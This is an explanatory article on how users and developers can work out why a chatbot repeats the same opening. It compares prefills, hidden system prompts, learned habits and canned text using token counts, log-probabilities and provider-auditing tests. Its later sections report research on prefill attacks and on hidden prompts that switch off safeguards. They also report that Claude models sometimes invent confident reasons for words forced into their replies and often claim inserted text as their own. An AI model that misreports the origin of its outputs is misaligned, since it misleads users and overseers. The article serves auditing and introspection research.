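The 5% in the table is the probability that a 97% habit would produce a run of 100, not the probability that the opening is a habit. To estimate the second probability, the user also has to consider how well a forced opening explains the run. A forced opening makes the run certain, so the run is about 21 times as likely under a forced opening as under a 97% habit (1 divided by 0.048). If the user had thought a habit 20 times as likely as a forced opening before seeing the run, the two would now be about equally likely. The run is only 1.1 times as likely under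 a forced opening as under a 99.9% habit, which would hardly change the user's estimate.

A run of identical openings is more informative when the questions vary, because few habits are equally strong in every context. Suppose a model opens with "Certainly" in 99.9% of replies to practical questions but only 50% of replies to bad news. If it receives 100 practical questions, there is a 90% chance that every reply will open with "Certainly". If ten of the 100 messages contain bad news instead, the chance falls to about 0.09%.

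A developer can collect up to 128 replies to one question with a single request, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for an older interface that the company still supports. To vary the questions, the developer has to send separate requests.

A single reply without the repeated opening can be more informative than 100 replies with it. It rules out software that adds the same visible words to every reply, as long as nobody changed the software in the meantime. The software may still add the words selectively. For example, it could add a greeting only to the first reply in a conversation, add it only for a test group of users, or leave it out when the model refuses a request. A user who finds exceptions can check whether they have something in common. A pattern would suggest a software rule but wouldn't prove one, since a learned habit can also depend on the topic or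 the stage of the conversation.

### Requests that conflict with the opening

All the candidate causes can produce the same opening in replies to ordinary questions. They are easier to tell apart when a user makes a request that a reply with that opening can't satisfy. If a service opens every reply with "Certainly!", the user could ask for an answer entirely in French, a reply whose first word is "Seven", or the number of days in a week as a single digit and nothing else.

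A visible prefix stays in all three cases. With a canned message, the answer to the last request might read "Certainly! 7", because the model wrote only the digit and the application added "Certainly!" in front. With a prefill, the model has already processed "Certainly!" and may continue with a full sentence. An opening that comes from a habit or a hidden instruction usually disappears, because the user's request makes other openings much more likely. In the reply to the French request, "Certainly!" before a French sentence suggests fixed text, whereas "Certainement !" suggests that the model is carrying a habit or an instruction over into French.

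The request has to rule out the opening itself, since "Certainly! 7" would satisfy an instruction to be brief or to use plain text.

The rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much one such request could contribute.

| Cause | Assumed chance that "Certainly!" stays | Assumed chance that it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim prefix, prefilled or canned | 98% | 2% |
| Hidden instruction | 30% | 70% |
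| Learned habit | 10% | 90% |

If the opening stays, the likelihood ratio for a prefix over a habit is 0.98 / 0.10, or 9.8. This one reply is much stronger evidence for a prefix than 100 ordinary replies, which gave a ratio of 1.1 over a 99.9% habit. The ratio for a prefix over a hidden instruction is lower, about 3.3. If the opening disappears, the evidence favours a habit over a prefix by 45 to 1.

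Multiplying the ratio for each new request would be a mistake, because the same habit may persist through all of them. The 10% in the table could mean that nine habits in ten always change on request and one in ten never does. A habit that persisted after the first request would then persist after the other two, and the ratio after three failed requests would be about 9.4, rather than the 940 or so obtained from 9.8 × 9.8 × 9.8. Very different requests help, since a habit that persists when the model is asked for French may still stop when it is asked for a digit.

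Some cases don't fit the assumed pattern. Some habits persist despite the user's request, and a firm hidden instruction can outrank that request. Inserted text can cause the opposite error if it adapts to the request. For example, an application might store its greeting in several languages and omit it when the user wants only a number. The opening would then change with the request, as a habit usually does.

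### Joins, fragments and punctuation

An abrupt shift between a reply's opening and the rest also suggests that a canned message was inserted. For example, the reply may greet the user twice, or open with a cheerful "Certainly!" before refusing. This isn't proof, since a model with a strong habit of writing "Certainly!" can also do so before a refusal.

A smooth transition from the opening words to the rest of a response is weak evidence against a prefill, because the model adapts to the words it has to continue. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an OLMo 3 base model attempted 500 maths problems four times each. When its response had to begin with "Okay", practically all the responses were in the first person and 97% contained some checking of the work. Without that requirement, the figures were 65% and 49%. The supplied word changed the style of the whole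 response to match the opening.

In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made it harder for models to adapt their wording to a changed opening. They took existing reasoning from three small DeepSeek models, replaced only the first word, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. In one example, "Okay" became "First", so the reasoning began "First, so I need to figure out how many goldfish". Despite the slightly awkward phrase, the model reached the correct answer in 224 more tokens, compared with 659 before the change.

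On a set of school maths problems, the smallest model needed an average of 1,461 more tokens when its reasoning began with "Okay" or "Alright", compared with 419 or 525 when "To" or "First" was inserted instead. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to about 86% or 87%. An inserted word can therefore change a reply considerably without causing an error that a reader would notice. The shorter length wouldn't reveal the insertion either, because reasoning also tends to be short when the model chooses "To" or "First" itself.

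A reply that starts mid-structure is a better sign of a prefill. If the first visible character of a JSON record is the quotation mark of a field name, the service probably prefilled the opening brace and left it out of the returned text. But the application may instead have cut too much when removing an introductory phrase, or lost the first piece of the reply before displaying it. If every JSON reply lacks the brace but ordinary prose arrives complete, a prefill is more likely than an occasional display fault.

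Identical punctuation across topics can come from stored text or a learned habit. A stored "Certainly!" always has its exclamation mark, but a model can also learn the punctuation along with the word. Sun and colleagues replaced every word in replies from five commercial models with a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet points. A classifier still identified which model had written them 73.1% of the time. Variation in punctuation is more useful. If some replies begin with "Certainly!" and others with "Certainly," the software can't be attaching one fixed text that includes the punctuation. It could still be prefilling the word alone and leaving the model to choose what comes next.

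### Delivery in one block

Many services stream their replies, sending each piece of text as the model generates it. A canned message already exists when the reply begins, so it can appear all at once, followed by a pause and then the model's words in small pieces. A prefill that the service returns with the reply could arrive the same way.

The application may hide this difference. It can collect several tokens before displaying them, or release stored text gradually so that it looks typed. A model's own words can also arrive unusually fast. OpenAI's older interface lets a developer supply text that the reply is likely to contain, such as a file that needs only small changes. The model still generates the reply, but the service can return it much faster if the tokens match the supplied text.

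Monitoring the network connection may not reveal more, because OpenAI by default adds random characters to a separate field in each streamed piece so that the piece's size doesn't reveal its content. A sudden block of text that contains only the repeated words is worth noting, but it isn't enough to identify a cause without other evidence.

### What returned log-probabilities cover

A developer who queries a model directly may be able to see how likely each word was. In OpenAI's older interface, the developer can request the log-probability of every output token and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A token outside the top 20 gets a value of −9999.0.

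One request that returns log-probabilities can distinguish rates that would otherwise take about a hundred replies to separate. An opening with a probability of 97% has a log-probability of about −0.03, and one with a probability of 99.9% has about −0.001. Either a habit or an instruction could produce such values.

A low log-probability is more revealing if it recurs. Suppose "Certainly" opens 100 replies in a row, each time with a log-probability of −3 (about 5%), and another word is always listed as more likely. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce that run. A temperature near zero wouldn't explain it either, because the software would then choose the more likely word. Something else must be selecting "Certainly", such as a token bias, which this interface accepts but OpenAI's newer one doesn't.

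This reasoning requires log-probabilities from before the software intervened. OpenAI's reference does not specify whether a token bias affects the reported values. If the bias does affect them, a word it makes certain would have a log-probability near zero and look like a strong habit. A developer could check by applying a large bias to an unlikely word and reading its log-probability.

Prefilled tokens probably have no log-probability in the output, because the model didn't generate them. OpenAI's description covers output tokens, and text that a developer supplies in an earlier assistant message is input. A similar setting in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, covers tokens "chosen by the model at each step". Neither description mentions prefills, and a provider that returns the prefix as part of the reply, as Mistral does, might also return log-probabilities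 for it. The safest check is to send a known prefill and see whether its tokens appear in the log-probability list.

If the list of log-probabilities starts only after the repeated words, the model probably didn't generate those words. A canned message that an application adds later won't be in the service's output. OpenAI keeps a separate list of log-probabilities for refusals that the model writes, which helps a developer tell them apart from an application's stored apology.

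Log-probabilities aren't always available, even to developers. OpenAI warns that support for its settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a developer requested log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through a Google interface that imitates OpenAI's, and got an error for an unknown setting. People who use a finished chatbot normally can't request them.

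### The signs compared

In this table, a forced opening is one that the model processes and continues, such as a prefill or the result of constrained decoding. Each column assumes a single cause.

| Sign | Forced opening | Hidden instruction | Learned habit | Canned message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same opening in 100 varied replies | Expected | Possible if the model almost always complies | Possible if the habit is strong on every topic | Expected |
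| One reply lacks the opening | Only if the software applies it selectively | Expected now and then | Expected now and then | Only if the software applies it selectively |
| The opening stays when a user asks for a bare digit | Expected, unless the text adapts | Possible if the instruction is firm | Uncommon, but stubborn habits exist | Expected, unless the text adapts |
| Abrupt join or second greeting | Uncommon, except under a conflicting request | Uncommon | Uncommon | Common |
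| The reply starts mid-structure | Common if the service omits the prefill | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Identical punctuation on every topic | Expected if the fixed text includes it | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| The opening arrives in one block | Possible if the service returns a prefill | Possible if the application groups tokens | Possible if the application groups tokens | Common, unless the application releases it gradually |
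| Low log-probability in every reply | Possible with a token bias or format rule | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Not applicable |
| No log-probability for the opening | Likely for a prefill, unlikely for constrained decoding | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |

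## Comparing services and counting tokens

A learned habit stays with the model's weights wherever they run, while an inserted instruction has an effect only where someone adds it. The simplest way to use this difference is to ask the same model the same question through the chatbot's app, through the API and, if the weights are public, on a local copy with the bare template.

### The same question through three routes

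The API leaves out whatever the app adds, though the host may still insert text. A local copy runs with only the weights, the template and the tester's own settings.

| App | API | Local copy | Likely source of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Common | The weights, or the template itself |
| Common | Common | Rare | Text or settings added by the host, or different weights |
| Common | Rare | Rare | Text added by the app, or a different version of the model |
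| Rare | Common | Common | A learned habit that the app suppresses |

These readings assume that all the routes run the same version of the model at the same temperature. If a company updates its app before its API, a difference between their outputs may come from the weights.

Chance can also produce a difference. Suppose 8 of 10 replies from the app open with "Certainly", but only 2 of 10 from the API. A permutation test estimates how often such a gap would arise if the choice of app or API made no difference. The tester pools the 20 replies, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of ten and counts the "Certainly" openings in each, then repeats this many times. A gap at least as wide as 8 to 2, in either direction, appears in about 2.3% of shuffles, and this share is the p-value. Testers usually treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of a real difference and say that the test rejects.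 Otherwise they say that it accepts, which means only that there was too little evidence of a difference.

In late 2024, a comparison of this kind helped explain why ChatGPT broke off its answers when certain names came up. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists six of them: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a question about David Mayer made the chatbot stop partway through its answer, erase the text and display an error message. 404 Media's reporter got the same error in tests with Zittrain and Turley, described in *Not Just 'David Mayer'*.

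Willison noted that OpenAI's API had no such problem. A refusal learned in training would probably have appeared there too, so the cause was more likely in the app. The model had also begun to answer before the text was erased, which fits a filter better than a learned refusal. OpenAI at first spoke of protecting people's privacy, then said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. After the fix, the magazine Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT responded normally to that name but still gave an error for the other five, as it would if one name had been removed from a list.

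The comparison shows where the block is but not why OpenAI put it there. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused the Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards of claiming to know the reason when he was only speculating. Edwards replied that the names were on a hard-coded filter dating from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, an Australian mayor ChatGPT had made false claims about.

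ChatGPT's weights are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI could add a local copy to the comparison. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and also ran it in its own app, so outsiders could compare the two. In early 2025, users reported that the app would start to answer questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, then erase the answer. Local copies did not erase anything, but they still declined some of these questions or gave the Chinese government's position. The erasures therefore came from the app, and the remaining evasions probably came from training. However, many people who ran "DeepSeek" at home were using smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. These have different weights from R1, so they were a poor match for the model in the app.

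### Counting the tokens in the input

If two routes give different replies, something differs between them, but it may not be added text. The input token count, which services usually report, can give more direct evidence. AgentProv, the method Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, includes a check based on this count.

1. The tester sends the endpoint a message without a system prompt.
2. She applies the official chat template to the same message on her own computer and counts the tokens.
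3. She subtracts her count from the number that the provider reports.
4. She repeats this with other messages to see whether the difference stays the same.

Wang and colleagues sent four short messages, three times each, to endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosting providers. On one endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B, the provider always reported 25 more tokens than the local count. In Llama's bare template, a one-character message takes 11 tokens: one to open the sequence, four for the user's header, one for the character, one end marker and four for the assistant's header.

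| Message | Local count | Reported count | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 11 | 36 | 25 |
| 20 tokens | 30 | 55 | 25 |

A constant token surplus suggests a fixed piece of inserted text, because a different tokenizer would normally produce a surplus that changes with the message.

The fixed text need not be an instruction. Wang and colleagues leave the two date lines in Llama's official template out of the local count because a provider may legitimately omit them. These lines and the markers around them total 25 tokens when the date has the form "26 Jul 2024". The endpoint may therefore have added only Llama's own header, although Wang and colleagues list it among those with a hidden prompt.

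Of the 75 endpoints in the scan, 33 (44%) deviated from the official template, but not all of these deviations indicate hidden prompts. Only nine endpoints had a constant surplus: 25 tokens on one, 12, 7 and 6 on three others, and a single token on each of the remaining five. Other endpoints reported fewer tokens than expected, which suggests a shorter template, or gave different counts for the same message, possibly because the provider spreads requests over servers with different settings.

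A surplus shows how much text was added, but not its content or position. At three to four characters per token, 25 tokens come to between 75 and 100 characters. That is enough for the instruction "Begin every reply with 'Certainly'.", but also for a safety reminder or a date. Mistral's usage figures count a prefix as input, so a surplus of one token could be a "Certainly" prefilled at the start of the reply, a stray space or a duplicated start marker.

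Some insertions produce no surplus. A canned message, a token bias and a format rule all leave the input unchanged, and a provider may exclude its own prompt from the count it reports. The reported count may also be wrong. *IMMACULATE* (2026) cites earlier work on providers' financial motive for misreporting, since they earn more when they report more tokens and customers can't watch the model generate them. But a constant surplus of one token would earn a provider very little.

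A provider could also add text to only some requests. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that inflates the length of replies to a random share of requests, and the same arithmetic applies to text added to the input. If a provider adds text to a random 10% of requests, there is about a 28% chance that none of twelve calls will contain it.

The check needs a public tokenizer and template. Wang and colleagues could compute a local count for only 84 of the 358 endpoints they found on OpenRouter. Without a local count, a developer can still compare the token counts two services report for the same message, but won't know which service added text.

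### Tests that compare wording

Even a real surplus of tokens may not affect the replies. Statistical tests can show whether the replies differ from those of a trusted copy of the model, and the choice of copy determines what a difference means.

Levin and colleagues developed Prompt Detective to test whether a service uses a leaked prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025) describe it in detail in *Don't Change My View*. The test requires a candidate prompt and access to the model the service runs.

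1. The tester puts a set of questions to the service and collects several replies to each.
2. She puts the same questions to the model under the candidate prompt.
3. An embedding model turns every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. She averages the lists in each group and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
5. She shuffles the replies to each question between the two groups, recomputes the similarity and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as in the real data, or lower.

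A p-value below 5% indicates that the two prompts differ. A higher value doesn't prove that they match.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for ideological steering. They wrote pairs of prompts, added a religious or political slant to one prompt in each pair, and ran them on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They also altered Grok 4's published prompt. Across these experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and gave 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed. A rejection is hard to interpret because even typing errors in a system prompt can cause one, as Kröger and Barkett point out. A leaked prompt that is right except for a few words might therefore fail the test. It would also fail if the service had moved to a newer model.

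Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording directly. Their reference is either a copy of the released weights or an earlier set of replies from the same service, and they typically collect ten replies to each of 25 prompts. For two replies to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

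MMD = average k within the reference group + average k within the service's group − 2 × average k between the groups.

The statistic is close to zero if both groups come from the same distribution, and a permutation test shows how far from zero it would be by chance.

Suppose the reference model answers a request once with "Here is the recipe" and once with "Here is a recipe". These answers match at three of four positions. The service adds "Certainly" to the start, so its first four words are "Certainly here is the" and "Certainly here is a", which also match at three positions. No positions match between the groups, because the extra word shifts the others by one place. The result is 3 + 3 − 0 = 6, the same as if the two groups had no words in common.

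Even a missing space can have this effect. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one service consistently dropped the space at the start of its replies. The position-by-position test rejected every time, but in only 21% of trials after they put the space back.

In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting known alterations, such as watermarks or less precise weights. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the released weights. The endpoints of Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the researchers disclose the connection. These results are now mainly of historical interest because providers have had two years to change their software.

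Zhu and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on exact positions. It needs a local copy of the model whose token probabilities the tester can read.

1. The tester sends the service about 100 ordinary questions and collects one reply to each.
2. The local copy answers each question 100 times.
3. She looks up where each token of a reply ranks in the local copy's list of likely next tokens. The reply's score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks.
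4. For each question, she finds the share of local replies that score lower than the service's reply.
5. She checks whether these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if both models behave alike.

A token in first place contributes 0 to the sum and one in 25th place about 3.2. A four-token reply with one token in 25th place and three in first therefore scores about 0.8, which is 3.2 divided by four. If 90 of the 100 local replies score lower, the share is 0.90. When a hidden instruction makes a service open with a word the model would seldom choose, the shares tend to bunch near 1. Since the questions look like ordinary traffic, a provider can't easily recognise the test and send those requests to a better model.

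### A test that compares choices of tool

A system prompt that changes the wording of a reply may not affect the model's other behaviour, so Wang and colleagues record which tool the model picks when several would do the same job. In one example, the user asks for a team meeting on Thursday at 2pm, and the model can use any of four calendar tools with different names but identical descriptions. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and Wang and colleagues attribute these preferences to training.

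The tester gives the model 20 tasks of this kind, 50 times each, with the tools in random order. She then compares how often the service and a trusted copy choose each tool. If the trusted copy picks one of two tools 40% of the time and the service picks it 70% of the time, each tool's share differs by 0.3. That task adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 to a total, before a scaling that is the same for every task. The tester then runs a permutation test on the total. The trusted copy can be a local one or, for a closed model, the developer's own API. Wang and colleagues tested nine OpenAI models through OpenRouter this way, and all nine matched OpenAI's API.

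| Test | What it compares | Reference it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Detective | Average meaning of the replies | The same model, run with a candidate prompt |
| Model Equality Testing | Tokens or characters at each position | The released weights, or earlier replies from the same service |
| Rank-based uniformity test | How likely the local copy finds each reply's tokens | A local copy with readable probabilities |
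| AgentProv's tool-choice test | Choices between equivalent tools | A local copy, or the developer's own API |

### False alarms when only the system message changes

Wang and colleagues checked how much a system message alone can distort the results of the last three tests. They ran five small open models on their own computers and compared each model without a system message to the same model with one of three messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights never changed, so any sign of a substituted model was a false alarm.

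| System message | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The tool-choice test's only false alarm came from a small Gemma model that wrote its tool calls in a different format under the customer-service prompt. For the Qwen2.5 model, the single space may have replaced the default instruction in Qwen's older templates, which would make it a larger change than it seems.

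With only 15 comparisons, a true rate of 30% could still occasionally produce a result as low as 1 in 15. Results were less favourable in another experiment, where Wang and colleagues added instructions like those given to software agents, asking for one well-formed tool call. The tool-choice test then raised false alarms for two of six models, so a prompt about tools can evidently change which tool a model chooses.

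The text tests correctly detected that the replies differed, which is what a user who suspects a hidden prompt wants to know. They were wrong only about the model. Zhu and colleagues treat hidden prompts as something their test should catch. In their experiments, it reliably detected all three hidden prompts they tried, each meant to switch off a model's safeguards, on both models.

### Combining the tests with the token count

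A text test and a tool-choice test can be more informative together than alone when their results disagree. If the wording differs from the reference but the choice of tools is the same, something has changed, but probably not the weights, since the tool-choice test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment. If there is also a token surplus, an inserted prefix is a likely reason for the change in wording.

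Wang and colleagues looked for this combination on nine endpoints.

| Endpoint | Token surplus | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 7 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
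| Llama-3.1-8B | None | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Qwen3-8B | None | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Mistral Nemo | None | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Four of the five endpoints with surplus tokens fit the pattern expected if the provider added text without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues call this interpretation correlational. The providers have not disclosed which model or prompt they use, so nobody can check it.

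The correlation is weak. Model Equality Testing also rejected three of the four endpoints without a surplus. It accepted only one endpoint in total, and even if the surplus had nothing to do with the results, there would be a four in nine chance that this endpoint had no surplus. Three of the four fitting cases also depend on a single extra token. The single-space experiment makes it plausible that one token could change the wording enough, but something else on those endpoints may have changed it.

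Wang and colleagues suggest that the text added on the Llama-3.2-3B endpoint was long enough to change the choice of tools as well. This explanation is doubtful if the 25 tokens were only Llama's date lines. The local copy used the model's native template, so it probably received the same lines. In that case, different or less precise weights would better explain the three rejections.

### Quantization, silent updates and serving faults

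Providers often quantize models, which means storing the weights with fewer bits per number to save memory and computing time. The rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested quantized versions of two models. At 8 bits, all three tests accepted both models. At 4 bits, both text tests rejected both models, while the tool-choice test rejected the Llama model and accepted the Qwen model. The 4-bit Qwen model therefore produced the same disagreement between tests as a hidden prompt does, and a tester who found an extra token on such an endpoint could easily blame the wrong cause.

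Rounding mainly affects the choice between almost equally likely tokens, so it is unlikely to explain an opening that appears in nearly every reply from one service and hardly any from another. It can still affect a test of the whole text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the distance between two instances of the same model can be quite large even at a reputable provider, so a large distance does not prove deception.

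A developer may also update a model without announcing it. Gao and colleagues found that their test could detect fine-tuning as light as one pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An outsider who keeps dated replies can compare new replies with them to find roughly when the wording changed. She can't tell from the replies alone whether the developer changed the weights or the prompt, but if the reported token count rose on the same day, a new prompt or template becomes more likely.

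Regular monitoring produces false alarms. With a 5% threshold and one test a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93% if nothing changes. Kröger and Barkett mention this problem. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test.

Bugs in the software that runs a model can create unintended differences. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025.

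- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On Amazon's Bedrock service the share never exceeded 0.18%.
- A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belonged in the reply, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. It occurred only on Anthropic's own API.
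- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token from the draw. Anthropic confirmed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models, again only on its own API.

Anyone who compared Claude on Anthropic's API with Claude on Bedrock in those weeks might have found a difference and suspected a hidden prompt. None of the three faults added text to the input, so a token count would not have supported that suspicion.

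The compiler bug could have affected openings directly. If "Certainly" has a probability of 97% and the software excludes it from sampling, the reply has to start with one of the words that share the other 3%. A learned opening would then disappear from some replies even though neither the prompt nor the weights had changed. The bug depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic withdrew the faulty code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4, ten days after it went live. A tester who repeated the comparison two weeks later would no longer have seen that difference, but a hidden prompt or a learned habit would probably still have been there.

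## Whether a model can recognise text placed in its own reply

A user who can't compare services can still ask the chatbot whether it chose its opening words. The answer is informative only if the model processes inserted text differently from its own and can report the difference. If the opening is a learned habit, the model would also need some knowledge of its habits. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and a model can have one without the others.

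### Lower entropy on a model's own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model read replies to 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work. It had written some of the replies itself, and models from four other developers had written the rest. The entropy (uncertainty) of its next-token predictions was lowest on its own replies. When all five models read all the replies, each was most certain on its own text. Overall, they report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own output than on text from elsewhere.

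Post-training produces this difference. The Llama base model's entropy was about the same on all the replies, whoever had written them. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to text in the user's turn and text without a template. The gap between a model's own replies and those of other chatbots was also larger in larger models, rising from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

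Part of the explanation is how surprising each incoming token is. If the model gave a token the probability p, its surprise is S = −log p. The average surprise of tokens drawn from a distribution equals the distribution's entropy H, so S − H shows whether a token was more surprising than the model's own uncertainty would suggest. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to fixed texts and found that the entropy of the next prediction, H′, approximately follows

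(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

The sensitivity a was similar in all their conditions. The constant β was strongly negative in the chat format and near zero elsewhere, so in a chat the model becomes more certain even after a token of ordinary surprise. An unexpected token counteracts this increase in certainty. When the researchers shifted the internal values that track surprise towards higher levels, entropy rose, which is evidence that surprise is a cause of higher entropy and not just a side effect.

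A model could react this way simply because its own text is predictable to it, without any judgement about who wrote the text.

### Topics settled before the first word

Most chat requests leave the model some choice, and a post-trained model seems to make part of that choice before it writes anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey collected 50 answers to each of eight vague requests, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For every request, the post-trained Llama model chose fewer topics than its base version did.

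They then prefilled two to four words about a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". The model would have written these words anyway if asked to describe haggis, but after the vague request about food they usually conflict with the topic it was about to choose. For all eight topics, the rest of the answer (tokens 6 to 300) had higher entropy in the conflicting case. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but its abstract, section heading and figure all report higher entropy.) The pattern reversed in the base model, possibly because the prefill narrowed a wide range of possible topics.

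Two inserted words can therefore leave a measurable effect on the next few hundred tokens, at least when they change the subject.

### What a verbal report depends on

The same Llama model could sometimes report the insertion. A system prompt told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and asked it to answer the question and then give a verdict. For five of the eight topics, prefills of 4 to 15 tokens reliably led to a correct verdict. The model gave "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%.

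Asvin G. and Lindsey altered the model's cache to find out what the verdict depended on. The cache stores internal values for every earlier token, which the model uses to compute the next one.

1. The model receives the vague request about food and an answer with a prefilled opening about haggis.
2. In a separate run, the model processes the request to describe haggis, and the researchers save the cached values for that request.
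3. They put these values in place of the ones for the vague request. The visible text and the cached values for the answer stay the same.
4. The model goes on to its verdict.

After the swap, the probability of "prefilled" fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. In the reverse swap, the model had answered without a prefill, and the researchers replaced the values for the vague request with those for a request about another topic. For all eight topics, a swap at some point in the process led the model to falsely report a prefill.

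The swap worked even when it was made just before the model assessed its finished answer. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with its stored plan only when it has to give a verdict. The researchers also divided the swap's effect into a part that involved the internal values for surprise and entropy and a part that did not. Only the second part reversed the verdict on its own. The verbal report thus relies on a different mechanism from the rise in entropy, so a model whose predictions react to an insertion may still say that it wrote the inserted text.

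*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers inserted a concept into the model's internal values for earlier text, without changing the text. By default, the model's replies denied that anything had happened, even though its middle layers carried a clear signal of the insertion. The signal weakened in the last few layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms increased by only 0.6%. A model's reports can therefore depend heavily on what the prompt suggests is possible.

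### A forced word and an invented reason

A model can disown even a single word placed in its reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He inserted a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

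Lindsey then repeated the test, adding a pattern of internal values associated with "bread" while the model was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the forced word as intentional more often. A pattern for a random other word had less effect, and adding the "bread" pattern after the forced answer did not increase acceptance. Whether the model accepted the word therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, as in the cache experiment.

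When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. It stated one such reason confidently, although Lindsey had supplied both the word and the internal pattern that made it seem intended. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. In another of his tests, Opus 4.1 had to notice and name an inserted concept, and it succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings.

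### How often Claude Opus 4.5 detected an insertion

"Bread" was a random word, so it was easy to disown. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested more natural text in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They generated 1,527 everyday questions with two options, such as whether to spend a weekend in the countryside or the city. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice across seven rewordings. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

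The researchers had each model write text in favour of the option it usually rejected, inserted that text into a new conversation and let the model continue. They then told the model that some of its earlier content might come from a "prefill attack" and asked it to answer immediately with "me" or "not me". They repeated the test with insertions that imitated five of the model's own untouched replies. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5.

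| Inserted text | Detected | Detected after style imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of visible reasoning, cut off mid-sentence | 34% | 6% |
| First 15 to 30 words of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| A complete earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 did not flag any untouched replies, so a "not me" answer in this setting is good evidence of an insertion. A "me" answer is only weak evidence that the reply was untouched, since the model also gave that answer for at least 65% of the insertions.

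The wording of the question made a large difference. Accuracy rose for every kind of insertion when the model could reason first, or when it was told how prefills work and what signs to look for. Under the strongest questioning, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning. The model detected fewer insertions than with the standard question when it was only asked whether it had written every word, with no mention of prefill attacks, which is probably closest to what an ordinary user would ask.

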